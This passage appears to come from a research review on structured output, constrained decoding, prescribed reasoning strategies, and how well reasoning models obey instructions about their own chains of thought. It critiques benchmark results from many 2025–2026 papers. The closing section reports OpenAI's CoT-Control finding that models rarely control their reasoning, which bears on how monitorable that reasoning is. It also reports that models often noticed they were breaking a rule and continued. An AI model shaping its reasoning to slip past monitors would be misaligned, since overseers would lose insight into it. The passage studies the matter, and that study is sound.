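|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Olmo3-7B | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | −1.0 | −0.9 |

For the first three models, the mask nearly doubled the loss. In other cases it removed most of the loss. When asked for LaTeX on the same problems, Nemotron3-Nano lost 24.7 points without a mask and 4.2 with one. The average of 1.6 points combines large effects in both directions, so a developer running one particular model can't rely on it.

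Requesting a format may lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. In about 110,000 pairs of responses, the formatted response was shorter than the free one 71 percent of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct free answers were least likely to become wrong when the length hardly changed, while more than 40 percent became wrong when the response shrank or grew the most. The pattern was almost the same with and without the mask. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the model compressing its working to fit the template.

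If so, separating the reasoning from the formatting should help, and it did. Using a second call to format a free answer significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. Letting the model think before its formatted reply improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11. In some tests, though, the second call produced accuracy 10 to 15 points above that of the free answers it started from. Copying those answers faithfully into JSON could not have raised accuracy, so the second call seems to have done more than reformat. It may have corrected some answers or completed others that had been cut off.

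When asked for a format, the newer closed models Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points on average, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. GPT-5.4 nano still did badly when the decoder enforced a format other than JSON. With XML, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it on enforced JSON but not on other formats. These results show that a request for structure need not reduce accuracy, but four models from three companies are too few to show that the problem is disappearing.

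### Why masking the answer cannot hurt

Nguyen and colleagues approached the question from the decoder's side. Their proof, from October 2026, holds the prompt x and the written reasoning R fixed and asks what a mask does to the probability of the correct answer, Y*. The mask divides the probability of each permitted token by Z, the total probability of all tokens permitted at that step. If the rule permits the whole of Y*, the mask never blocks one of its tokens, and so

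$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{Z_1^* \, Z_2^* \cdots Z_T^*} \;\geq\; P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and the stars mark the values of Z along its path. Each Z is a share of the total probability, so none can exceed 1, and neither can their product. Dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't make a probability smaller.

Suppose the correct answer consists of two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.80. The probability of the whole answer is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. At the second step, the other 20 percent goes to tokens that break the rule, such as a unit of measurement where only digits may appear. Z is then 0.80 at that step and 1 at the first, and the answer's probability becomes

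$$\frac{0.60}{1 \times 0.80} = 0.75$$

If 10 percent of the probability at the first step had also gone to invalid tokens, the result would be 0.60 / (0.90 × 0.80), or about 0.83. If the model gave no probability to invalid tokens along this path, the mask would change nothing.

The proof concerns sampled answers, whereas most of the experiments in the paper took the most likely token each time. The conclusion still holds for those experiments, because if each token of the correct answer was already the most likely one, it remains so after some of the other tokens are removed.

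The guarantee holds only if the rule permits every answer the user would accept. Many applications accept JSON inside code-block markers, but a typical schema forbids the markers, so the mask blocks some acceptable answers and the proof no longer applies. A mask that contradicts the prompt can reduce accuracy. In a small test, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then used a mask that permitted only substitutes such as "Good" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. With a mask that permitted only the two requested words, it stayed the same or rose slightly. Despite the drop, the researchers regard the result with substitutes as promising for filtering out banned words.

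### Why the proof stops at the answer

When the model also has to write the reasoning, its accuracy depends on how often it produces each chain of thought and how likely each chain is to lead to the correct answer. Masking the answer can only raise the chance that a given chain leads to the correct answer, but masking the reasoning changes how often the model produces each chain, which can raise or lower accuracy.

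Suppose a model uses one method half the time and gets 90 percent of those answers right, and uses another method the other half and gets 30 percent right. Its overall accuracy is 60 percent. A rule that blocks the weaker method raises accuracy to 90 percent, and a rule that blocks the stronger one lowers it to 30 percent, although neither rule forbids the correct answer.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases for such rules:

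- The rule excludes every combination of good reasoning and correct answer. Accuracy falls to zero.
- The rule permits only good reasoning that ends in the correct answer. Accuracy rises to 100 percent, but writing such a rule would normally require knowing the solution already.
- The rule keeps some good chains and some bad ones. The effect then depends on the proportions, and the theory makes no prediction.

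Action menus and prescribed strategies both belong to the last case. A strategy prompt also changes x, which the proof holds fixed. The theorem therefore provides no evidence about whether making a model follow a strategy is harmful.

*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) is an example of the last case. It used constrained decoding to force a model's reflections on its own answers into a fixed structure, and accuracy fell from 50 to 38 percent. The structure turned 23 correct answers wrong and 11 wrong answers correct. A split this uneven could still be due to chance (McNemar's test, p = 0.059), but the result shows that one rule can block good reasoning on some questions and bad reasoning on others.

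### Gains from ruling out impossible answers

The proof also predicts that a mask should help more when it excludes more wrong answers along the path to the right one, because the product of the Zs is then smaller. A mask that only enforces a layout should do little for a model that already follows it. A validity constraint should help more because it uses knowledge of the task.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the last-letter task with In-Writing, which keeps the reasoning the same with and without the mask, as the proof requires. The validity constraint again required exactly four letters:

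| | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

The format constraint made almost no difference except for Qwen3.5-2B, which often failed to produce the required layout without it. The validity constraint added 1 to 17.4 points, and the largest model gained the least.

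Some of this gain comes only from better formatting. One model worked out the letters H, E, N and E but was marked wrong for putting spaces between them. A program that deletes spaces would have fixed that answer, but not one with the wrong number of letters, as in the earlier "aaday" example. On GSM8K, the constraint mostly turned answers such as "28.00" into "28", a difference that matters only to a strict program.

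Llama3-8B's gain of 17.4 points also depends on the baseline. When a larger model extracted the answer from Llama3-8B's reasoning in a second call, accuracy was already 68.7 percent without a mask and rose to 71.3 percent with one. The mask therefore corrected a weakness in how the small model copied out its answers, and it added little when the larger model did the copying.

### One forced phrase as a test of restricted reasoning

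Nguyen and colleagues tested only one constraint on the reasoning itself, forcing it to begin with "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, the effect on seven models ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.5. On the 2026 AIME problems, three of four models gained between 1.1 and 2.4 points, but Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2 to 55.6 percent. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the 6.6-point loss is about two problems per run.

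A forced opening is too weak a restriction to provide much evidence about action menus. This one added little to the request, because most of the prompts already told the model to think step by step. Forcing "Okay" as the first word had much larger effects in the R1-Distill experiments. A fair test of a menu would have to enforce the type of each step and compare the result with the same menu offered only as an instruction. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they took their phrase from earlier research and offer no practical way to find good constraints on reasoning.

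### How both 2026 papers can be right about the decoder

Lee and colleagues report a small average loss from masking, while Nguyen and colleagues prove that there can't be one. The results are compatible because their masks covered different text. In the single-call tests by Lee and colleagues, the grammar governed the whole reply, including the field in which the model reasoned. Their XML grammar didn't allow "<" and ">" inside that field, since XML uses them for tags, so the model couldn't write inequalities there in the usual notation. It isn't known whether this caused many errors, but on MATH-500 the XML mask increased the loss by 4 to 8 points for five of the six open-weight models. The proof doesn't rule out such a loss, because the mask changed the reasoning.

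The papers also scored unreadable output differently. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the mask raised the share of valid output from 55.7 to 92.2 percent, while accuracy slipped from 57.3 to 55.7 percent. They gave credit for correct answers in invalid formats, but Nguyen and colleagues did not. Suppose that correct and incorrect answers were equally likely to be in a valid format. Under strict scoring, accuracy would then have been about

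$$0.573 \times 0.557 \approx 32\% \ \text{without the mask}, \qquad 0.557 \times 0.922 \approx 51\% \ \text{with it}$$

The same outputs would show a loss of 1.6 points or a gain of about 19, depending on the scoring. Strict scoring is appropriate when a program has to read the answer without help. Lenient scoring is better for finding out whether a mask damages reasoning, because it doesn't credit the mask with answers the model had already worked out.

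Some of the results that Nguyen and colleagues present in favour of masking may partly reflect how responses were scored. When they required JSON from the first token, the mask also covered the reasoning, as it did for Lee and colleagues. Qwen3-1.7B then scored 9.8 percent on the last-letters task with the mask and zero without it, but its masked responses averaged 73 tokens and its unmasked ones 192. Some models responded to this prompt by explaining their work in prose and adding the JSON at the end, which the strict scoring rejected. By forcing a bracket at the start, the mask may have prevented useful reasoning while making the result readable. With In-Writing and the same validity constraint, Qwen3-1.7B scored 65.2 percent.

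On the harder version with eight names, the same model's masked JSON was readable 96 percent of the time but never correct. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this outcome "wrong answer, valid schema" and argues that it is especially dangerous for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, because they may have to work through a problem in writing and have less capacity to spare for the format.

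*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss to the restriction, while Lee and colleagues attribute most of it to the request. On 200 GSM8K problems, asking for JSON had little effect on three models or helped slightly. Enforcing it lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b by 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B by 25.3. The models' separate thinking phase was off, so any working had to fit inside the JSON. The result therefore doesn't contradict the proof, but it does conflict with a general rule that the prompt causes most of the loss. Lee and colleagues didn't test Llama-3.1-8B or gpt-oss-20b, and they used harder mathematics, so the difference may come from the models, the problems or both.

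How much room a model has to reason explains more of these results than how strict the rule is. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o scored 56 percent on hard mathematics problems with a free chain of thought, 51 percent in its provider's JSON mode and 40 percent when the prompt alone asked for JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 34 percent when the prompt contained a 1,774-character schema, and 10 percent when it had to reply through a function call, where it filled in the arguments without reasoning first.

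## Do stronger models still gain from prescribed strategies?

Most tests of menus, perspectives and strategies used models that are now weak, including the small models in menu search. Some recent closed models lose little or no accuracy when asked to answer in a specific format, but changing the format demands much less than changing how the model solves the problem. There are two opposite predictions about what happens to prescribed strategies as models improve.

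According to the compensation view, a strategy supplies something a weak model lacks. A model that doesn't check its work benefits from an instruction to do so. The instruction becomes useless once the model checks unprompted, and harmful if it replaces a good method with a worse one. According to the capacity view, a strategy only helps a model that can carry it out. Stronger models follow instructions better and make fewer mistakes within each step, so they should gain more.

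In this section, "reliability" means accuracy, except in one experiment where a language model judged open-ended answers.

### Fewer errors leave less to gain

A shrinking gain doesn't by itself confirm the compensation view, because an accurate model has few errors left to correct. Suppose a strategy corrects a share f of the answers that a model would otherwise get wrong, and spoils a share b of those it would otherwise get right. If the model's accuracy under free reasoning is a, the strategy changes it by

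$$\Delta = f(1-a) - b\,a$$

Suppose a strategy corrects 20 percent of a model's wrong answers (f) and spoils 2 percent of its right ones (b), whatever the model's accuracy. A model with 60 percent accuracy gains 8 points and loses 1.2, a net gain of 6.8. A model with 95 percent accuracy gains 1 point and loses 1.9, a net loss of 0.9. The two effects cancel out at an accuracy of f / (f + b), or about 91 percent.

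The compensation view makes a stronger claim, that f falls or b rises as models improve, while the capacity view implies that f rises. Researchers can test either view only by counting corrected and spoiled answers separately, and few do.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports how many answers changed from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, when models used harnesses. These are programs, written here by AI coding agents, that guide a model through a particular type of task. One harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 48.8 to 91.2 percent, and another raised Gemini-3.5-flash's from 76.1 to 93.9. By these counts, the harnesses corrected about 88 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's errors and 81 percent of Gemini's, while spoiling about 6 and 2 percent of their correct answers. The correction rates were fairly similar, so Gemini gained 18 points rather than 42 mainly because it had fewer errors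 to correct. However, a harness may do part of the task itself, so this is weaker evidence about strategies that the model has to carry out alone.

### Five patterns of thinking at four model sizes

Wen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPatterns-21k*, trained models to think in a prescribed pattern, which avoids relying on a prompt that a model might ignore. They took 21,000 questions with answers and had GPT-4o write five versions of the thinking that might lead to each answer:

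- *Monologue* is free-form, with hesitations and changes of direction.
- *Decomposition* works through a fixed series of steps, from defining the problem to combining the solutions of its parts.
- *Self-ask* is a dialogue in which a mentor questions a learner.
- *Self-debate* has two sides argue for and against a solution.
- *Self-critic* consists of a draft answer and comments on its weaknesses.

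The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on each version, and trained another copy of each on the answers alone. The questions and answers were always the same, so only the thinking differed.

The main test was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A language model compared each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won:

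| | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 23.4 | 44.3 | 53.6 | 68.0 |
| Monologue | 32.5 | 31.2 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| Decomposition | 21.9 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| Self-ask | 26.4 | 46.6 | 62.8 | 68.1 |
| Self-debate | 25.2 | 42.4 | 50.7 | 70.6 |
| Self-critic | 30.3 | 39.2 | 62.0 | 71.4 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that models below 30 billion parameters can benefit from most structured patterns, while 32B models do better with free thinking. Decomposition fits this conclusion best, beating monologue by 15.5 points at 7B and losing to it by 20.8 at 32B.

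The results at the other sizes don't fit the compensation view. It predicts that 3B models need structure most, but monologue beat all four structured patterns at both 3B and 14B. On average, the structured patterns scored 6.6 points below monologue at 3B, 12.5 above it at 7B, 7.7 below at 14B and 6.4 below at 32B. Without the 7B models, there is no trend with size.

The 7B monologue score is also odd, because it is lower than that of the 3B model trained on the same material and 13 points lower than that of the 7B model without thinking. On AlpacaEval 2, a second set of 805 requests, monologue again scored lowest of the five patterns at 7B. Wen and colleagues give only one result for each combination, so one poor training run could account for most of the apparent advantage of structure in small models.

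At 32B, self-critic and self-debate came within about a point of monologue, so the large model did badly with decomposition but not with structure in general. Part of decomposition's loss may come from short answers. AlpacaEval 2 gives scores before and after a correction for length, and the correction raised decomposition's score at 32B from 24.7 to 35.6 percent, about twice the increase for any other pattern at that size. Short answers don't explain the whole loss, because even the corrected score was below the 40.8 percent for no thinking.

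These results are also limited evidence about accuracy. GPT-4o had the answer when it wrote the thinking, so the models learned from text that led towards a known conclusion. The judge chose answers by preference, and many open-ended requests have no correct answer to compare them with.

### Five prompting styles on fifteen open models

In *StyleBench*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025) used prompts to prescribe five reasoning styles to 15 open models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. They tested the models on GSM8K, AIME, the Game of 24, logic questions and common-sense questions. The styles were an ordinary chain of thought, two that ask for brief notes or symbols (Chain-of-Draft and Sketch-of-Thought), and two based on search (Tree-of-Thought and Algorithm-of-Thought). The Tree-of-Thought prompt told the model to imagine three experts working together, and no program carried out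 the search for either search-based style.

The search styles outperformed simpler styles mainly on AIME and the Game of 24, and only in models above 15 billion parameters. On GSM8K, an ordinary chain of thought was best in every size group. These results support the capacity view for search, but not for structure in general.

Guo and colleagues also argue that structure cannot make up for missing capacity. In one AIME problem, someone adds up the page numbers of a book, counts one page twice, and gets 1,986. A 3B Qwen model tried a book of 60 pages, whose numbers add up to 1,830, and answered that the repeated page was 156, which is not in the book. The correct answer is page 33 of a 62-page book. The model's tidy steps included one labelled "verification", but it didn't catch the mistake.

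The figures for the common-sense questions are less convincing. Models with 5 to 15 billion parameters averaged slightly over 6 percent at best, while larger models averaged more than 30 percent with every style. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20 percent. A score of 6 percent probably means that the grading program failed to parse most of the answers. The prompts asked for a "final numerical answer" even though the options were letters. In a separate table, a 7B Qwen model scores between 73 and 81 percent on the same task, and that alone would lift the average of the four mid-sized models to at least 18 percent, well above the reported 6 percent.

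The finding that compliance improves with scale is based on case studies, mostly of small models that failed to put the final answer in a box. One of the published cases is evidence against it. When asked to combine 2, 2, 7 and 10 into 24, gpt-oss-120b gave no final answer in four of the five styles, whereas a 3B model gave none in only one. The limit of 2,048 tokens may have cut off the larger model. The 3B model's four answers all said that there was no solution, which Guo and colleagues count as correct, although (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2 = 24.

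### Models that already reason before answering

Training may matter more than size, because reasoning models have already learned to write a long chain of thought. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight prompts on ten collections of multiple-choice questions. They used eight models without a reasoning phase and four open reasoning models, two from the gpt-oss family and two from the Qwen3 family. These are the average accuracies for six of the prompts:

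| | Without a reasoning phase | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 48.3 | 70.8 |
| Think step by step | 52.7 | 70.7 |
| Think as a reliability engineer | 52.5 | 70.3 |
| Gather information, plan, then solve | 52.9 | 70.3 |
| Invent similar questions first | 53.0 | 70.5 |
| Write a background document first | 47.2 | 67.9 |

Models without a reasoning phase gained about four points when asked to think. Prescribing a plan added only 0.2 points over "think step by step", so the gain came from reasoning itself rather than from a particular strategy.

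The plan lowered the reasoning models' accuracy by 0.5 points. The 95 percent interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.4, so a substantial average benefit is unlikely. Similarly, in the LSAT experiment, a five-step strategy made almost no difference to the best models. Writing a background document was the only technique that clearly did harm.

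The compensation view explains these results well, since a prompt to reason is redundant for a model that does so anyway. But the results could also arise if the prompt corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates in every model. If "think step by step" corrected 14 percent of wrong answers and spoiled 6 percent of correct ones in both groups, the first group would gain 4.3 points and the second would lose 0.2, close to the measured changes. Testing each prompt on one model with its reasoning phase on and off would help separate the two explanations. Preet and colleagues made this comparison in GPT-5.4 only with the direct prompt, and found that turning the phase on raised accuracy by 12.7 points.

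Averages can also hide strategies that suit one type of model and not another. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested four strategies on eight questions about how competing firms choose their locations, scored from 0 to 10. A strategy called "commitment" raised the average score of GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, by 0.21 and lowered that of GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, by 0.63. "Separation" lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.40 and raised GPT-5-mini's by 0.31. The other two strategies lowered both models' scores, GPT-5-mini's by more. After correcting for four comparisons, the difference between the two models' score changes is significant only for separation, and eight questions are too few to generalize from.

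*Less Is More* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b's accuracy ranged from 58 to 70 percent with prescribed mathematical frameworks, compared with a baseline of 68 percent. On 50 problems, that is between five fewer correct answers and one more, which could be due to chance.

### Few tests on frontier models

Few published experiments prescribe reasoning strategies to the most capable commercial models. Preet and colleagues tested several of these models with only the direct prompt, because they couldn't keep the conditions on the companies' servers constant.

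*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) makes the most direct claim that prescribed strategies become harmful as models get stronger. Its strategy, "Sculpting", told the model to act as a purely mathematical engine, use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid common sense. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o scored 97 percent with these rules and 93 percent with an ordinary chain of thought. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.0 percent with the rules and 96.4 percent without them. In one problem, a phone was "two times older" than another that was one year old. With the rules, GPT-5 took this to mean three years old instead of two.

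The loss on GPT-5 is 31 problems, which is hard to attribute to chance, while the gain on GPT-4o is only four. Other details weaken the evidence. Khan lists a GPT-5 version dated October 2024, about ten months before that model's release. One published example treats 17 as a wrong continuation of the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, although the terms increase by 1, 2, 3 and 4, which makes 17 the natural next term. A ban on common sense is an unusual strategy, and its failure is little evidence against a more sensible one. GPT-5.1 lost 3.7 points when it answered sub-questions separately, as described earlier, which is better evidence that a prescribed procedure can harm a strong model.

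Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-Solve*, tested the compensation view on four recent models and conclude that the data strongly support it. Their main example is HumanEval, a set of programming problems. But the published scores for other tasks show a different pattern. These are the changes in accuracy, in points, when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning:

| | HumanEval | MATH500 | MMLU | AIME |
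|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −15 | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +26 | −6 | −30 | +13 |
| Qwen3-Max | +9 | −15 | −30 | −20 |
| Qwen3-30B | +46 | −27 | −22 | −7 |

On MATH500 and MMLU, the weaker models lost far more accuracy than GPT-5. Zhou and colleagues write that on MATH500 the best method's advantage over a direct prompt shrinks from 23 points for Qwen3-30B to zero for GPT-5. This conflicts with their own results, in which the direct prompt was also the best method for Qwen3-30B.

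Some of the large changes probably reflect answers that the grading program couldn't extract. Qwen3-30B solved 18 percent of HumanEval with the direct prompt and 96 percent with a method that writes and runs code in stages, a difference too large for reasoning alone to explain. In the same study, GPT-5's score on GAIA, a set of research tasks, rose from 28 percent with the direct prompt to 72 percent with a method that alternates reasoning and actions. Only the second method included web search, so the gain can't be credited to the strategy.

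### Harder tasks and missing habits

Task difficulty explains some results that model size does not. *Reveree* (2026) tested AI agents on reverse engineering challenges, which involve finding a hidden string by working out what a compiled program does. On an easy set, agents solved between 85 and 88 percent of the challenges with each of four prompting strategies. On a harder set, the best model, Opus, scored about 48 percent without a strategy, 50 percent when it alternated reasoning with actions, and 55 percent with Reflexion. The other models gained roughly 6 to 12 points, compared with 7 for Opus. Relative to their original scores, they improved by 19 to 35 percent, compared with 14 percent for Opus.

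The strategies worked by making agents check their findings more often and spend less time reanalysing the same program. A strong model can therefore still benefit from a strategy on problems it often fails. Similarly, *THEMIS* (2026), a test of detecting fraud in scientific figures, found that step-by-step prompting helped GPT-5 and helped the weaker Llama 4 Maverick more.

The best evidence for the capacity view comes from ill-structured problems, which have no clear-cut method. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and unsuccessful reasoning by 18 models and turned the successful patterns into instructions. For a dilemma, the model had to identify the conflicting values, list possible resolutions, and then trace the consequences of each. Such guidance raised the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 points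 on ill-structured problems overall and by 18.8 points on dilemmas, but weaker models lost accuracy.

Models most often started building a solution before working out what the problem involved, whereas successful reasoning began with identifying the problem's main features and constraints. The guidance therefore compensated for a weakness that even the strongest models still had, and only those models could correct it when told to. But because dilemmas have no agreed solution, the size of these gains depends heavily on the grading standard.

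## Do models reason in the way they are told to?

A prescribed strategy can help or harm a model only if the model uses it. Most of the experiments on strategy prompts, including the test of a five-step prompt on the law school exam, didn't measure whether the model used the strategy. Since 2025, several groups have measured this directly, mostly with much simpler instructions. They found that reasoning models often break a rule in their chain of thought even when they can follow the same rule in their replies.

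In this section, "reliability" means accuracy, which some of these studies measured alongside adherence.

### Scoring the reasoning separately from the reply

Because tags separate a model's reasoning from its reply, a program can check either part against a rule. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, define their adherence score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i, \hat y_i)$$

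where n is the number of questions, x is the instruction, ŷ is the part of the output under test, and g is 1 if that part follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. If the rule is "no commas", a single comma in 2,000 words of reasoning makes g zero. The score ignores whether the answer is correct.

Kwon and colleagues used two prompts to compare the model's reasoning with its visible reply. One told the model to apply the rule to its reasoning. The other told it to set out its reasoning in the reply and apply the rule there. The second task is probably easier, because the model has usually solved the problem by the time it writes its reply and only has to present the solution in the right form.

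Training may also explain part of the difference. Kwon and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models rewards correct answers and gives little weight to the text that leads to them. A model can therefore receive full reward during training even if it follows none of the instructions about the form of its reasoning.

### Six instructions in ReasonIF

ReasonIF dates from October 2025. It pairs 300 questions, from sources such as GSM8K, AIME and GPQA, with one of six instructions about the reasoning:

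- Use only a named language.
- Stay under a word limit.
- End with an exact disclaimer, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI".
- Put the reasoning in JSON.
- Write only in capital letters.
- Use no commas.

Six open reasoning models followed the instruction an average of 15.6 percent of the time in their reasoning and 57.3 percent in their replies. The best, Qwen3-235B, followed it 25.0 percent of the time in its reasoning and 78.7 percent in its replies, so the abstract is slightly off in putting every model below 25 percent. No model reasoned in JSON or in capitals when told to, although GPT-OSS-120B used JSON in 75 percent of its replies. Kwon and colleagues published the final version, with the same headline figures, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in July 2026.

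Even these low scores include some accidental compliance. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would score 27 percent on them. Every model scored over 27 percent, which is therefore a very low bar, though DeepSeek-R1 scored 100 percent and must have switched languages when told to. The word limit was set so that a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought would meet it without any instruction. A model that reasoned in English at that length and took no notice of the instructions would score about

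$$\frac{14 + 0.2 \times 53}{300} \approx 8\%$$

where 53 is the number of questions with a word limit. That is about half of the average score. ReasonIF doesn't subtract this baseline, which would be lower for models that reason at greater length.

Models also complied less on harder sets of questions. Across the five sources, adherence and accuracy were positively correlated for all six models, with an average correlation of 0.78. Each correlation is based on only five points, so it would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant alone. The agreement between models is better evidence than any single correlation, although the models all answered the same questions. Longer reasoning on hard problems doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern, because the correlations remained positive after correcting for length.

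When a model broke the rule, Kwon and colleagues told it and let it try again. This raised adherence by an average of 16.6 points, but every model stayed below 45 percent. The improvement was especially large for the word limit, but some of that gain didn't come from better instruction following, because models often wrote less the second time simply because their earlier reasoning was still in context.

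### Training a model to comply

Kwon and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on chains of thought that followed the instructions. To make these chains, they rewrote the model's own reasoning, using a simple program for rules such as capital letters and GPT-4o for translating and shortening. If a shortened chain was still over the word limit, they cut off the end.

| Training examples | Adherence in the reasoning | Accuracy |
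|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 77% |
| 238 | 27% | 73% |
| 953 | 44% | 68% |

The first 238 examples raised adherence from zero to 35 percent for capital letters, but only to 9 percent for JSON. Adherence to the word limit fell at first and rose only with the larger set.

Accuracy fell by 4 points and then by 9, or about 12 and 27 questions out of 300. The smaller loss could easily be due to chance. Kwon and colleagues attribute the losses to training on material unlike the test questions. Alternatively, the model may reason less well in the prescribed forms, as many models did when made to reason in the user's language. Training a second copy on the original, unrewritten chains would help to separate these explanations.

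### Does better reasoning make replies less obedient?

A model may also break rules about its reply because it reasoned at length first. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested this with MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems that each come with one, two or three rules about the reply. The rules cover matters such as language, length, keywords and punctuation. For a problem with n rules, the two scores are

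$$\text{hard} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i), \qquad \text{soft} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i)$$

where I(C<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if the reply follows rule i and 0 otherwise. A reply that follows two rules out of three has a soft score of 0.67 and a hard score of 0. Qwen3-14B had the highest hard score of the 23 models, at 50.7 percent.

Adding the rules usually made the mathematics worse as well:

| | Followed every rule | Correct without rules | Correct with rules |
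|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 | 52.9 | 31.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.6 | 44.1 | 44.3 |

Only the models in the last two rows lost no accuracy, and they rarely followed all the rules. They may have kept their accuracy by ignoring the rules.

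Among the 23 models in Fu and colleagues' study, those that solved more problems without rules also tended to follow more of the rules, with a correlation of about 0.77, calculated from the published scores. This comparison doesn't show the trade-off between intelligence and obedience that Fu and colleagues conclude exists. They also observe that replies were less often both correct and compliant than only one or the other, but that could happen even if correctness and compliance were unrelated. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 36 percent of problems correctly and followed every rule on 22 percent. If the two were independent, 8 percent of its replies would be both correct and compliant, 28 percent only correct, and 14 percent only compliant.

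Experiments that change a single model are better evidence of a trade-off. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on long chains of thought and then with reinforcement learning. Its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6 to 32.8 percent, while its hard score on MathIF fell from 16.0 to 7.6 percent. The same training lowered the hard scores of three other models by only about one or two points, but those scores had started at 10 percent or less and could not fall far.

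Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning makes a model more likely to overlook the rule because it puts more text between the rule and the reply. When they repeated the rules at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, its hard score rose from 43.8 to 59.3 percent, but its accuracy fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly by giving models the same instructions with and without a request to think step by step. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, 13 of 14 models followed fewer rules when they reasoned first. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 percent, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6 to 90.2. The paper's first version covered 15 models and the NeurIPS 2025 conference version covered more than 20, with the same overall result.

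Li and colleagues read the outputs to find out what went wrong. Reasoning helped with some rules, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but didn't keep to a word limit, or added a helpful comment after a phrase that was supposed to come last. The model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, also gave less weight to the words of the rule when the model answered after reasoning.

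A strategy prompt that makes a model reason for longer could therefore improve the solution but make the reply less usable. As one remedy, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to choose reasoning only when it was likely to help, and Llama-3-8B's score on IFEval recovered to 69.7 percent.

### CoT-Control and the effects of size, training and difficulty

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a larger test of whether the reasoning itself follows instructions. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with a rule about the reasoning, such as avoiding a keyword, using only lowercase letters, or adding a given word to every sentence. The share of chains of thought that comply, called controllability, ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percent across 13 reasoning models.

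When the researchers released CoT-Control, they reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions 2.7 percent of the time in its reasoning and 61.9 percent of the time in its output. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, instead reports 5 percent compliance in the same model's reasoning, on instructions like reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome". The 5 percent may cover only one kind of instruction, or it may be a revised overall figure. In either case, it is far below the model's compliance in its output.

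The models seem to have understood the rules. According to OpenAI, they often recognized in their reasoning that they were breaking a rule and continued anyway.

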